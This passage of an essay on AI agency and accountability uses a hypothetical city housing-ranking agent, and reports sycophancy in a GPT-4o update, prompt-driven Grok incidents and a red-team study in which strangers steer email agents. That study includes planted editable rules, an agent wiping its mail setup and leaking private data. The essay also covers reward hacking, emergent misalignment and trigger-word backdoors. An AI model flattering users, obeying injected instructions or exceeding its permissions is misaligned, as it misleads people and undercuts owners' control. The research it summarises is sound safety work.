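Dai calls List and Pettit's approach mechanistic because it defines an agent by its ability to take in information and act on it. She thinks AI researchers often assume this view without defending it. When they compare a language model's answers to moral dilemmas with people's answers, they often avoid saying how the model ought to answer. Dai argues that the view behind such comparisons still implies a goal for developers. If ethics is a matter of knowledge, as the view implies, then more data can only improve the model, and the ideal machine would simulate a perfectly ethical person, even though no such person exists.

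The alternative, which she calls volitional agency, comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. One of its two main elements is what Taylor calls strong evaluation. A weak evaluator asks only which action will lead to the better result, while a strong evaluator also asks what kind of person each motive would make her. The caseworker, for example, could approve the whole list unread and go home early. As a weak evaluator, she would only weigh a free evening against the risk of a complaint, but as a strong evaluator she would also ask whether she wants to be someone who approves decisions about families without reading their cases.

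The other element is original purpose. Taylor's example is a computer calculating a payroll. It is doing payroll only because somebody uses it for that. If someone else ran the same program to calculate the digits of pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Its purpose is derivative, whereas people and animals have purposes of their own.

Dai concludes that AI systems aren't volitional agents, because they have no desire to become anything and producing an answer doesn't change their weights. She considers a possible exception in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles. This looks a little like asking what kind of model would be better. But people wrote the principles, so she considers the purpose derivative.

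One reply is that people don't create their principles from nothing either. At the 2026 symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. If a purpose is derivative whenever something outside the agent caused it, nobody has original purposes. Taylor's payroll example makes the separate point that what the machine is doing depends on its user. That fits a program producing bare numbers but fits the housing agent less well. The agent looks up particular people and responds to what it finds about them, so changing the city's intentions could not turn the same night's work into a calculation of pi.

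The volitional view's remaining claim is that nothing matters to the machine. Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher of biology and mind, defended a version of this claim at the symposium. A living thing has to keep itself going, so some outcomes are good or bad for it. Language models don't maintain themselves this way, and he suggested that current AI might be intelligence without agency. This is a serious reason to deny that the housing agent has a stake in its work, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks goals in Dung's minimal sense. Dai herself admits that nobody can verify whether a system has original purposes, so she doubts that the volitional view could ever identify an AI system as responsible.

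Dai therefore recommends treating AI as the outcome of a political process where ethics is at stake. By "political" she means that people with conflicting aims, each deserving respect, contest what should happen. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This turns many one-off preferences into a general rule that the people choosing never agreed to. Dai contrasts this with elections, where a voter can lose and still accept the result because she accepts majority voting. Dai draws on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that people must keep taking part in the process and commit themselves to its results, and on the philosopher David Estlund's idea that a democratic procedure is legitimate partly because it tends to reach good decisions.

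For the housing office, this means the city could ask who wrote the page of instructions, whether anyone who had slept in a car was involved, and how an applicant could get it changed. Dai also suggests judging a system by the standards of its particular job, much as people hold a doctor to account for malpractice without first settling whether he is a bad person.

These are better questions for a city than whether its software has a self, but they don't depend on whether it does. A public company is the product of laws, votes and bargaining, and on List and Pettit's account it is also an agent. The political process behind the housing agent would still need scrutiny even if the software were an agent in every sense.

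### What observation and inspection can show

Wong distinguishes two ways of inspecting a machine when trying to determine whether it is an agent. A behavioural approach relies only on watching the machine and interacting with it, as a field biologist might with an unknown species. An architectural approach looks for the mechanisms that make action possible, as a physiologist would.

Behaviour can be misleading evidence of agency. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness in court with a recording of her testimony. Both produce the same words, but only the witness is bound by the rules of testimony. The paper argues that a language model is like the recording, and that it stops resembling an agent in new situations, under pressure from hostile users and when objectives conflict. But these failures are themselves behaviour, and a lawyer could tell the recording from the witness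 by asking a new question. The comparison is a good reason to test systems more widely, but it doesn't show that behaviour could never be enough to identify an agent.

Judging whether a system is an agent by its architecture raises a different problem. As Wong describes the method, a researcher picks some systems that are clearly agents, finds out how they work, and applies the lessons to doubtful cases. She must therefore decide which agents to start from, and which of their features matter, before she examines a doubtful case. If she starts from mammals, she may look for something like a nervous system, but she can't use that criterion if she also includes companies, which don't have one.

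In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues try to reduce this reliance on prior judgments by measuring how a system processes information. Class I systems map inputs to outputs without memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect their outputs, but they combine information in a fixed way. In Class III systems, what the system has done also changes how it combines information. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient.

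Even here, the result can depend on how the device is described. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. A typical device might switch the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C it keeps doing what it was doing before, so it has a kind of memory. A description that leaves out the gap between the two temperatures also leaves out this memory.

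### The argument from reference frames

Perhaps every verdict about agency depends on choices of this kind. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it does. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they write from the standpoint of reinforcement learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
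2. Most agents have several plausible boundaries.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
4. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on a principle for excluding trivial goals.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count.
6. So whether a system is an agent depends on these choices, which together make up a reference frame.

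The first premise comes largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two co-authors. Abel and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold under other definitions. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling the way with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a language-model agent can be drawn in more places. *SIA* (2026), an engineering paper on agents that improve themselves, separates the model's weights from the scaffold, which is the fixed code and text around the model, including the system prompt and the software that runs its tools. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) treats the prompt as what typically constitutes the agent, because it specifies what the model is and what to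 pursue. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also focuses on the scaffold, because engineers can enforce an identity there. An instruction to protect privacy has an effect only when it is active in the agent's current state, for instance in the text the model is reading.

Suppose the vendor built the housing agent from three sub-agents, all running the same model with different prompts. One reads the letters and marks each file complete or incomplete. Another looks up city records. The third ranks the files and has instructions to put complete ones first, which the prompt's author meant as a tie-breaker. Together they send every family with a missing page to the bottom of the list.

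If the agent is the model, it is a file of numbers that does nothing until software calls it, and it has no aims concerning housing. If each model with its prompt and tools is an agent, there are three agents, and none of them penalises missing pages. The reader only labels files, and the ranker never sees a page. If the agent is the whole group, it does penalise missing pages. Miehling and colleagues similarly argue that a group of fairly simple agents can have a kind of collective agency. An auditor who tested the sub-agents one at a time could pass all three and miss the fault.

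**Source of action.** A wall hit by a wrecking ball moves, but the push comes from outside the wall. Abel and colleagues draw here on Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who look for agents in causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what. Roughly, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects. They acknowledge that whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables the diagram includes.

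A diagram of the housing office might show only the city's instructions causing the ranking, with the software seeming just to carry them out. A second diagram could add a variable for how a family's place on the list affects its chance of a room. Suppose the software is told that rooms will now go to the families at the bottom. If it reverses the list, its ranking depended on what the ranking would bring about. A points table would produce the same list as before. Both diagrams describe the office accurately, but only the second can represent the software as an agent.

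**Goal.** Anyone can describe any system as if it had a goal. A rock aims to roll downhill, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output aims to give that output. Reinforcement learning makes the problem precise. Researchers who want to infer a system's goal from its behaviour look for a reward function *R* that the behaviour maximises. But if *R* is zero for every action in every state, all behaviour earns the same total, so whatever the system does is optimal. The same happens with

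*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the system does in state *s*, and 0 otherwise,

because the system then earns the maximum just by being itself. Observation alone can't exclude these functions, so researchers add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations or for goals that help predict behaviour.

The housing agent has several less trivial possible goals. It may aim to house the neediest families, to follow its instructions, to produce text like the text it was trained on, or to produce lists that caseworkers approve. On most nights these goals lead to similar rankings. But if a desperate family's file were missing a page, the first goal would lead to a different ranking from some of the others.

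**Adaptation.** In 1963, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A language model's weights stay the same while it works, and the same text and random numbers produce the same output. Viewed this way, the model is a fixed function that never adapts. But when the housing agent finds a database offline, it may try another, and later that night it may go straight to the second one because the text it reads still includes its earlier attempt. An observer who compares the agent's behaviour at nine o'clock and at midnight will say it has adapted.

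### Is agency only a matter of perspective?

Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. If they are right, agency on this view is not an objective feature of a system.

Frame-dependence alone doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to her seat and another relative to the track, but everyone who measures relative to the track will get the same value. Similarly, once two auditors agree to treat the three sub-agents as one system and to look for adaptation over one night, they can find out whether it adapts. The analogy is limited, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, so they can't yet say how two conflicting verdicts about a system are related.

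Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is the weaker part of their case, because only some frames help people predict what a system will do. If you say that a working thermostat aims to keep the room at 20°C, you can predict that it will run the heating for longer when someone opens a window. If you say that a rock aims to reach the valley, you will wrongly expect it to go round a wall. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour and don't exist only relative to an interpreter. Abel and colleagues accept that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing frames and leave the question to further research.

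Choosing the frame that predicts best doesn't always leave only one option. Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model and keeps the prompts. Someone who wants to know whether tomorrow's rankings will change has to treat the model as a separate part. A lawyer for the city who wants to know which families will lose out this winter does better to treat the whole installation as one system. Neither choice is arbitrary, because each frame is the better one for that person's question, but the right frame still depends on the question.

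Abel and colleagues say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that in some cases the choice of causal variables decides whether an agent appears, and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame and not in another. These premises support the demand that people state their frame, but they don't show that every verdict changes with the frame. A human adult may count as an agent in every frame that anyone would have a reason to use, and a rock in none. The housing agent is a harder case because the verdict on it changes between frames that sensible people do use.

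### Agency as ascription or impact

If purposes help to choose the frame, one could even say that calling something an agent is a practical act. Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, holds that people ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that they do so because they want to know whether something is responsible for what it does. On this view, they should ask why they want an artificial system to be an agent, and how such systems should fit into their lives and institutions.

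This account usefully makes people state their reasons for calling a system an agent. A vendor might do so to sell its product, and a regulator might do so to require a log of the system's actions. But if people call a system an agent in order to assign responsibility, they can't then defend the assignment by pointing out that the system is an agent. They need an independent reason, which will probably come from the capacities that the other accounts describe, such as control and understanding.

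Relational accounts instead define agency by its effects. The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted as an actor anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. On one version, an agent is whatever has an impact on the people trying to explain what happened. The housing software is then an agent on a night when the caseworker follows its ranking, but not on a night when she ignores the list and reads every file herself, even though the software did the same work both times.

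This kind of account helps find influences that an organisation chart leaves out. On the chart, the decision belongs to the caseworker, but the ranking, the click-to-approve button and the eighty seconds per file all affect her decision. Because the account counts the button as an agent alongside the person who clicks it, and nobody thinks the button did wrong, it can't be used to identify who is at fault.

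### Three things that remain open

People who say that it isn't fixed in advance whether an AI system is an agent may mean that the concept of agency leaves the case open, that society hasn't decided what role to give the system, or that nobody knows how it will behave. Any of these can be true without the others. Everyone knows what a thermostat will do and what it is for, yet accounts of agency differ on whether it is an agent. A newly hired caseworker is certainly an agent and has a job description, but her manager doesn't know how she will treat files with missing pages. An informal tenants' group may have clear aims and predictable habits even though nobody has decided whether the city must consult it.

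More facts about a machine won't settle what "agency" means. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into levels and notes that researchers disagree about which level should be called agency, while philosophers who write about morality and free will usually mean the highest. People can resolve this disagreement by saying what they need the word for. An engineer deciding which systems need an emergency stop can use Dung's efficacy and autonomy, but someone deciding whether an apology from the housing agent would mean anything needs a much more demanding account of agency.

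Society has to decide what role to give an AI system, but it can do so without settling what an agent is. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without being conscious. A legislature could give a machine some legal standing for practical reasons, or refuse it to a machine that passed every philosophical test.

How a system will behave is a question of fact, and evidence can answer much of it. Some uncertainty is unavoidable if the system is to be useful. Chai and Railton note that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, so people give such systems a goal and some constraints and let them find the means. The city bought its agent because nobody could write a rule for every letter. But unpredictability is not evidence that a system has a will of its own, since dice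 are unpredictable too, and it does not excuse neglecting tests. The city could have found the missing-page problem before the first night by running the whole system on old files, some with a page removed.

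## How designers and deployers shape what a system does

The model company, the vendor and the city have all influenced the housing agent's ranking before it opens its first file of the night. None of them knows much about what the others did, so whoever notices a bad ranking may not be able to tell whose choice caused it.

### The chain of influence

| What shapes the behaviour | Who controls it | When | Who else can usually see it |
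|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model company, and any vendor that trains the model further | Before release | Hardly anyone |
| Training objective and human feedback | The model company, using ratings from staff and users | Before release and at each update | Outsiders get a general description at best |
| Published behaviour rules | The model company | When it revises them | Everyone |
| System prompt | The model company, the vendor and the city can each add to it | At any time, within minutes | Often only whoever wrote it |
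| Tools and permissions | The vendor and the city | At installation, and whenever someone grants access | The city's technical staff |
| Weights and thresholds | The city, unless it keeps the vendor's defaults | At set-up | Applicants, if the city publishes them |
| The user's request | The caseworker | With each task | Whoever can read the logs |

The training objective is the score that training is meant to raise. Choices about training are slow and expensive to change, and they affect every customer of the model at once. The city can rewrite its prompt quickly, and the change affects only its own applicants. The caseworker has the least influence, though the form of her request can matter, since an interface may affect how honest people are when they delegate.

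Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Because several parties can give a model instructions, such rules need an order of authority. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own requirements first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's request. If the caseworker asked for an alphabetical list to save time, the city's instruction to rank by need should prevail. The company still has to train the model to follow this order, and the published rules don't show how well that training worked.

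### How one number decides a case

Suppose the city replaces its page of unweighted priorities with a formula:

score = *w* × risk of harm on the street + (1 − *w*) × chance of keeping the tenancy

The agent reads each file and estimates both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The city chooses the weight *w*. Two people want the last room. Applicant A has heart disease and sleeps in a doorway, so the agent puts his risk at 0.9, but he has already lost two tenancies, so it puts his chance of keeping a third at 0.3. Applicant B has a job and sleeps in her car. The agent puts her risk at 0.4 and her chance of keeping a tenancy at 0.9.

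| Weight on risk | A's score | B's score | Who gets the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.70 | B |

At a weight of 0.7, for example, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The agent has read the same letters and made the same estimates in every row, so the result depends on the weight the city chose. The scores are equal when *w* is 6/11, or about 0.55. A council that picked 0.5 because equal weights sounded neutral would have chosen B without discussing A or B.

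The formula is fixed, but the agent has a lot of discretion in making the estimates. How much the estimates matter depends on the weight. At 0.7, B would overtake A only if the agent underestimated A's risk by about 0.25. At 0.6, A leads by only 0.66 to 0.60, so an error slightly above 0.1 would be enough, and the agent could make one that large by misreading a single sentence about A's heart.

The vendor can also change the result without changing the weight. Suppose it redefines risk as the chance of harm within six weeks instead of three months, which halves both applicants' figures, to 0.45 and 0.2. With *w* still at 0.7, A now scores 0.405 and B scores 0.41, so B gets the room. The vendor may see this as a technical adjustment, and the city's published weight would be unchanged. Setting the weight therefore achieves little unless the city also defines what the numbers measure.

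Thresholds can matter even more than the ranking. If the agent forwards only files that score above 0.6, the caseworker never sees B's file at a weight of 0.7, and never sees A's at 0.4. However carefully she reviews the files she receives, she cannot correct the decision to leave one out.

### What training rewards

Model companies also choose weights, and their choices affect far more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After fine-tuning (further training) on examples of good answers, the model writes replies to prompts. The company rates each reply using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely. The company therefore shapes the model's behaviour by choosing the signals and their relative weights.

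The arithmetic resembles the city's formula. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. These figures are invented, but something similar seems to have happened in April 2025.

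OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. Among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

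OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the approval signal is a likely but unproven cause.

The tests before release did not catch the problem. The update scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, partly because people tend to like being agreed with. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test measured flattery, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

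OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Whether or not a model has goals, he was right that this one's behaviour didn't match what the company wanted. A published rule affects behaviour only through training and prompts, and the other things the company rewards can outweigh it.

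Users also played a part, because their thumbs-up clicks helped train a version of ChatGPT that encouraged other users' bad ideas, though nobody who clicked was asking for that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users and acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit them all.

### What a system prompt can change

The system prompt is the quickest way to change a deployed model. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without citing research or sources. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed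 xAI's review process, and that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing its prompts for public comment.

Publication did not prevent a worse incident two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that anyone could read this instruction. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) links the behaviour to the instruction and reports that xAI removed it on 8 July.

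xAI's own explanation was different. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed a code update late on 7 July that had brought back a set of outdated instructions for 16 hours. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. One told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

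On a site where some users post hatred, instructing a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation lets those users set its tone, even though most people would approve the instruction. This fits Musk's remark at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later he also blamed the training, writing in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

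All these explanations could be partly right. During training, the model learned how antisemites write, the prompt made it more likely to imitate them, and users supplied the posts to imitate. The two prompt changes came within days of each other, so it is harder to tell which mattered more. The ablations are better evidence than the timing, but they come from a company that was under heavy criticism, and outdated code is a less embarrassing cause than a line it had just chosen to add.

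The city could test its own instructions in the same way, by deleting one sentence and rerunning last winter's files. If applicants who wrote angry letters do better without a sentence about "cooperative" applicants, the council will know that the sentence had put them at a disadvantage.

### Strangers and other agents

Once an agent has an email account, people with no access to its training or its prompt can also steer it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, connected language models to email, a chat server and a computer of their own, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They distinguish three roles: the provider, which supplies the model; the owner, who sets up the agent and controls its permissions; and non-owners, who are everyone else. The agents could edit their own instruction files, so an agent might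 no longer be following the instructions its owner wrote.

A model's provider can influence an agent in ways the owner did not ask for. One agent ran on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked it about the prison sentence of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper publisher, the reply broke off halfway with an "unknown error". The same thing happened with a question about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the provider. An error message can't prove this, but the topics make it plausible. An owner who saw the message only once would probably have blamed the connection.

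In another case, a non-owner told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it first suggested weaker remedies. When she kept pressing, it asked her twice to confirm and then reset its entire email set-up. Its owner had to reinstall everything, and the secret remained in the mailbox on the email company's server. The people who set up the agent contributed to this outcome by giving it permission to wipe its email software but no means of removing one message.

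The wording of a request could matter more than its content. One agent refused when a non-owner asked for a Social Security number in its owner's email, but when he asked for the emails themselves, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

One researcher gained lasting influence over an agent he didn't own by persuading it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, so it was in effect a system prompt to which he could add rules at any time. The agent followed these rules, removing people from the server and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

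Agents sometimes steered one another towards caution. After two of them compared notes, one warned that the same researcher had asked both of them to move files and reveal what was on their machines. The other agreed to stop complying. Owners also kept some power. One agent spent over an hour promising to leave its server because a researcher insisted, but dropped the plan as soon as its owner told it to stay.

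These case studies give no failure rates. The researchers were trying to break early software and needed only one success to show a weakness. Several attacks also failed, including a request to forge an email's sender and attempts to hide instructions in images. So the study shows that non-owners can steer such agents, but not how often ordinary users would succeed.

Shapira and colleagues give a general reason to expect the problem to last. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. The model can therefore follow a developer's rules about whose instructions take priority only if it works out who wrote what. In the housing office, an applicant's letter is evidence about her case, but it could also contain an instruction to the agent. Applicants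 who knew to include one would gain an advantage over those who only described their circumstances.

Limiting an agent's permissions offers firmer protection than instructing it in a prompt. If the city never gives the agent an email account, nothing written in a letter can make it send an email. But the agent can then do less, and a city that bought it to save staff time will be tempted to keep adding permissions.

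### Agency spread over people and artefacts

Because so many influences shape one result, it may be a mistake to look for a single agent behind it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that when people act through technology, the agency belongs to a combination of user, designer and artefact, which they call triadic agency. They define "users" as those who commission an artefact for their own purposes. In the housing case, the user would be the city, not the caseworker.

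One example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in the company's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test. The software switched on equipment that cut pollution only during a test, and in normal driving emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's managers said the engineers had done this on their own, because they couldn't meet the standards with the engines they had and were afraid to tell their superiors.

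Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish two kinds of agency in the case. The software had causal agency, because it made a difference to what happened. The managers and engineers also had intentional agency, because their intentions set events in motion. Neither kind alone explains the fraud. The engineers could not have deceived the regulator without the software, and the possibility of writing it helped shape their intentions. The managers may not have intended to break the law, but they set the goals and ran a company in which engineers feared admitting failure.

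The account is useful because it leads investigators to look beyond the first culprit they find. They would examine both the managers' goals and the device that made cheating easy and hard to detect. Johnson and Verdicchio still assign responsibility only to humans, partly because holding people responsible gives them a reason to prevent harm. Their argument about agency doesn't depend on assigning responsibility this way.

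Three roles are too few for agents with email accounts, though. The researcher who kept editing the "constitution" had neither commissioned the agent nor designed it, and he wasn't part of the artefact. Calling him a second designer because he was writing its rules would stretch "designer" to cover anyone whose words reach the model. It seems better to keep the idea of combined agency and let the number of roles vary with the case.

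Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine a future Volkswagen that replaces its engineers with an AI system. The managers tell it to make the car pass the test without raising costs, and it invents a defeat device. Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the fraud back through an earlier triad to the people who built the system and those who commissioned it, and ask what those people had thought about illegal solutions. This behavior is now called reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in a test or reward to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

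### Behaviour nobody chose

A result can be traced to someone's choice even if that person could not have predicted it. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software would do because they wrote it to do that. A company that trains an AI model doesn't write the model's behaviour line by line, and even a small change in training can have effects that surprise its developers.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. It also sometimes recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans when asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would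 do as ruler of the world.

The researchers put eight such questions to the model many times, removed incoherent answers, and had another model rate the rest for harm. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers (roughly, harmful ones that its developers would not want), while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. These rates apply to questions the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that such tests may not predict harm in practical use.

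Comparison models help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect, because training on secure code did not produce it. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The code was identical in both cases, which suggests that the effect depends on the intention a reader would infer from the exchange. Someone who supplies flaws for a lesson is helping, whereas slipping them into a stranger's program is malicious. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and say much about the mechanism is still unclear.

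Other experiments have found the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which the effect followed from reward hacking, including in the kind of training that companies use for real products, and work in which it followed even from rewards with no harmful content.

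Inspecting the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained another model on the numbers without those instructions. The second model gave some misaligned answers, most often when the questions resembled the training data in format. An inspector might have noticed how often 666 appeared in that data. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment, using numbers from a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning. Even after the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, training on the rest could pass on the misalignment.

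Ordinary tests can miss the change as well. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request. Even without a trigger, a vendor that fine-tuned its model for housing work and tested it only on rankings might never ask a question that revealed the problem. Nobody has shown that training on careless housing decisions would have such broad effects, but the vendor can't rule them out without testing the model on other work.

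Betley and colleagues had chosen every example and run the training themselves, yet they got a result they had never considered, so influence isn't enough for foresight. Triadic agency correctly identifies them as the designers, and it would identify Volkswagen's engineers in the same way, even though the engineers got exactly what they had planned. OpenAI's flattering update falls between these cases. The company didn't want the flattery, but its staff had discussed the risk, and some testers had noticed that something was wrong.

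Prediction of these effects is also improving. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning does more harm on some questions than on others, and that a model's internal activity before the training could help to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. That is still some way from forecasting what a deployed agent will do. But Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025 that training on one task can change behaviour on others, so a vendor that fine-tunes a housing model today has had plenty of time to learn of the risk. The vendor may still not know which applicants will lose out until the model has processed their files.

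## What accountability requires, and the argument that no one is responsible

Suppose a mother spends January living in a car with her two children because her housing application was missing a page. In spring she learns that software ranked the applications, and she asks the city who is responsible. She could be asking what caused her low rank, who deserves blame for it, who has to explain it to her, or who will make up for what she lost. An official who answers only one of these questions may seem to have answered them all.

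### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers an influential definition from the study of public administration, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist.

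In the housing case, the actor could be the head of the housing department and the forum a committee of the city council. She has to explain why files with missing pages went to the bottom of the list. Councillors can ask what tests her department ran and conclude that it ran too few. They may then order a review of last winter's refusals or call for her resignation. If she could decline to attend, or if the councillors could only listen, she would not be accountable to them, even if she gave them information.

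Bovens counts the possibility of consequences as part of the definition of accountability, whether or not any follow. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose mismanagement, and a parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Publishing the agent's instructions makes the city more transparent and helps a forum hold it to account, but nobody has to read the instructions or answer questions about them. If the city consults homeless people before setting priorities, they gain influence over the policy, but accountability concerns what officials did afterwards. The city controls the agent by limiting its permissions, but it can do so without explaining itself to anyone.

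### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

Accountability differs from causation, moral responsibility and liability. People cause a harm if their actions contribute to it, and they are morally responsible for it if it is appropriate to blame them. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, whether or not the person is morally at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other valuable parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one did.

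The missing-page fault shows how someone can bear one of these kinds of responsibility without another. The engineer whose tie-breaker put complete files first helped cause the mother's refusal, but she doesn't deserve blame if she had no way of knowing its effect. The head of the department may have to answer to the council for a fault she neither caused nor knew about. The city's insurer may have to pay although it had nothing to do with the ranking. A manager who noticed the fault and kept quiet is morally responsible even if no forum ever calls him to account.

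A forum can start work before anyone knows who was at fault. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. Finding out who is to blame is therefore part of the forum's job, so a city can't excuse itself from answering questions on the ground that its system is too complicated for anyone to know.

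### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. She relied on Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. She described four barriers that hide the cause or the fault, or that let people avoid answering for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, applies these barriers to machine learning.

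Many hands are a barrier because a harm with many contributors may have no obvious culprit. In machine learning, one group may choose the data, another the type of model, and a third which trained version to release. They may also build on a general-purpose model trained by people outside the project. For the housing agent, the chain includes the model company, the vendor, the city and its caseworker. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such a chain as a technical problem that people can solve.

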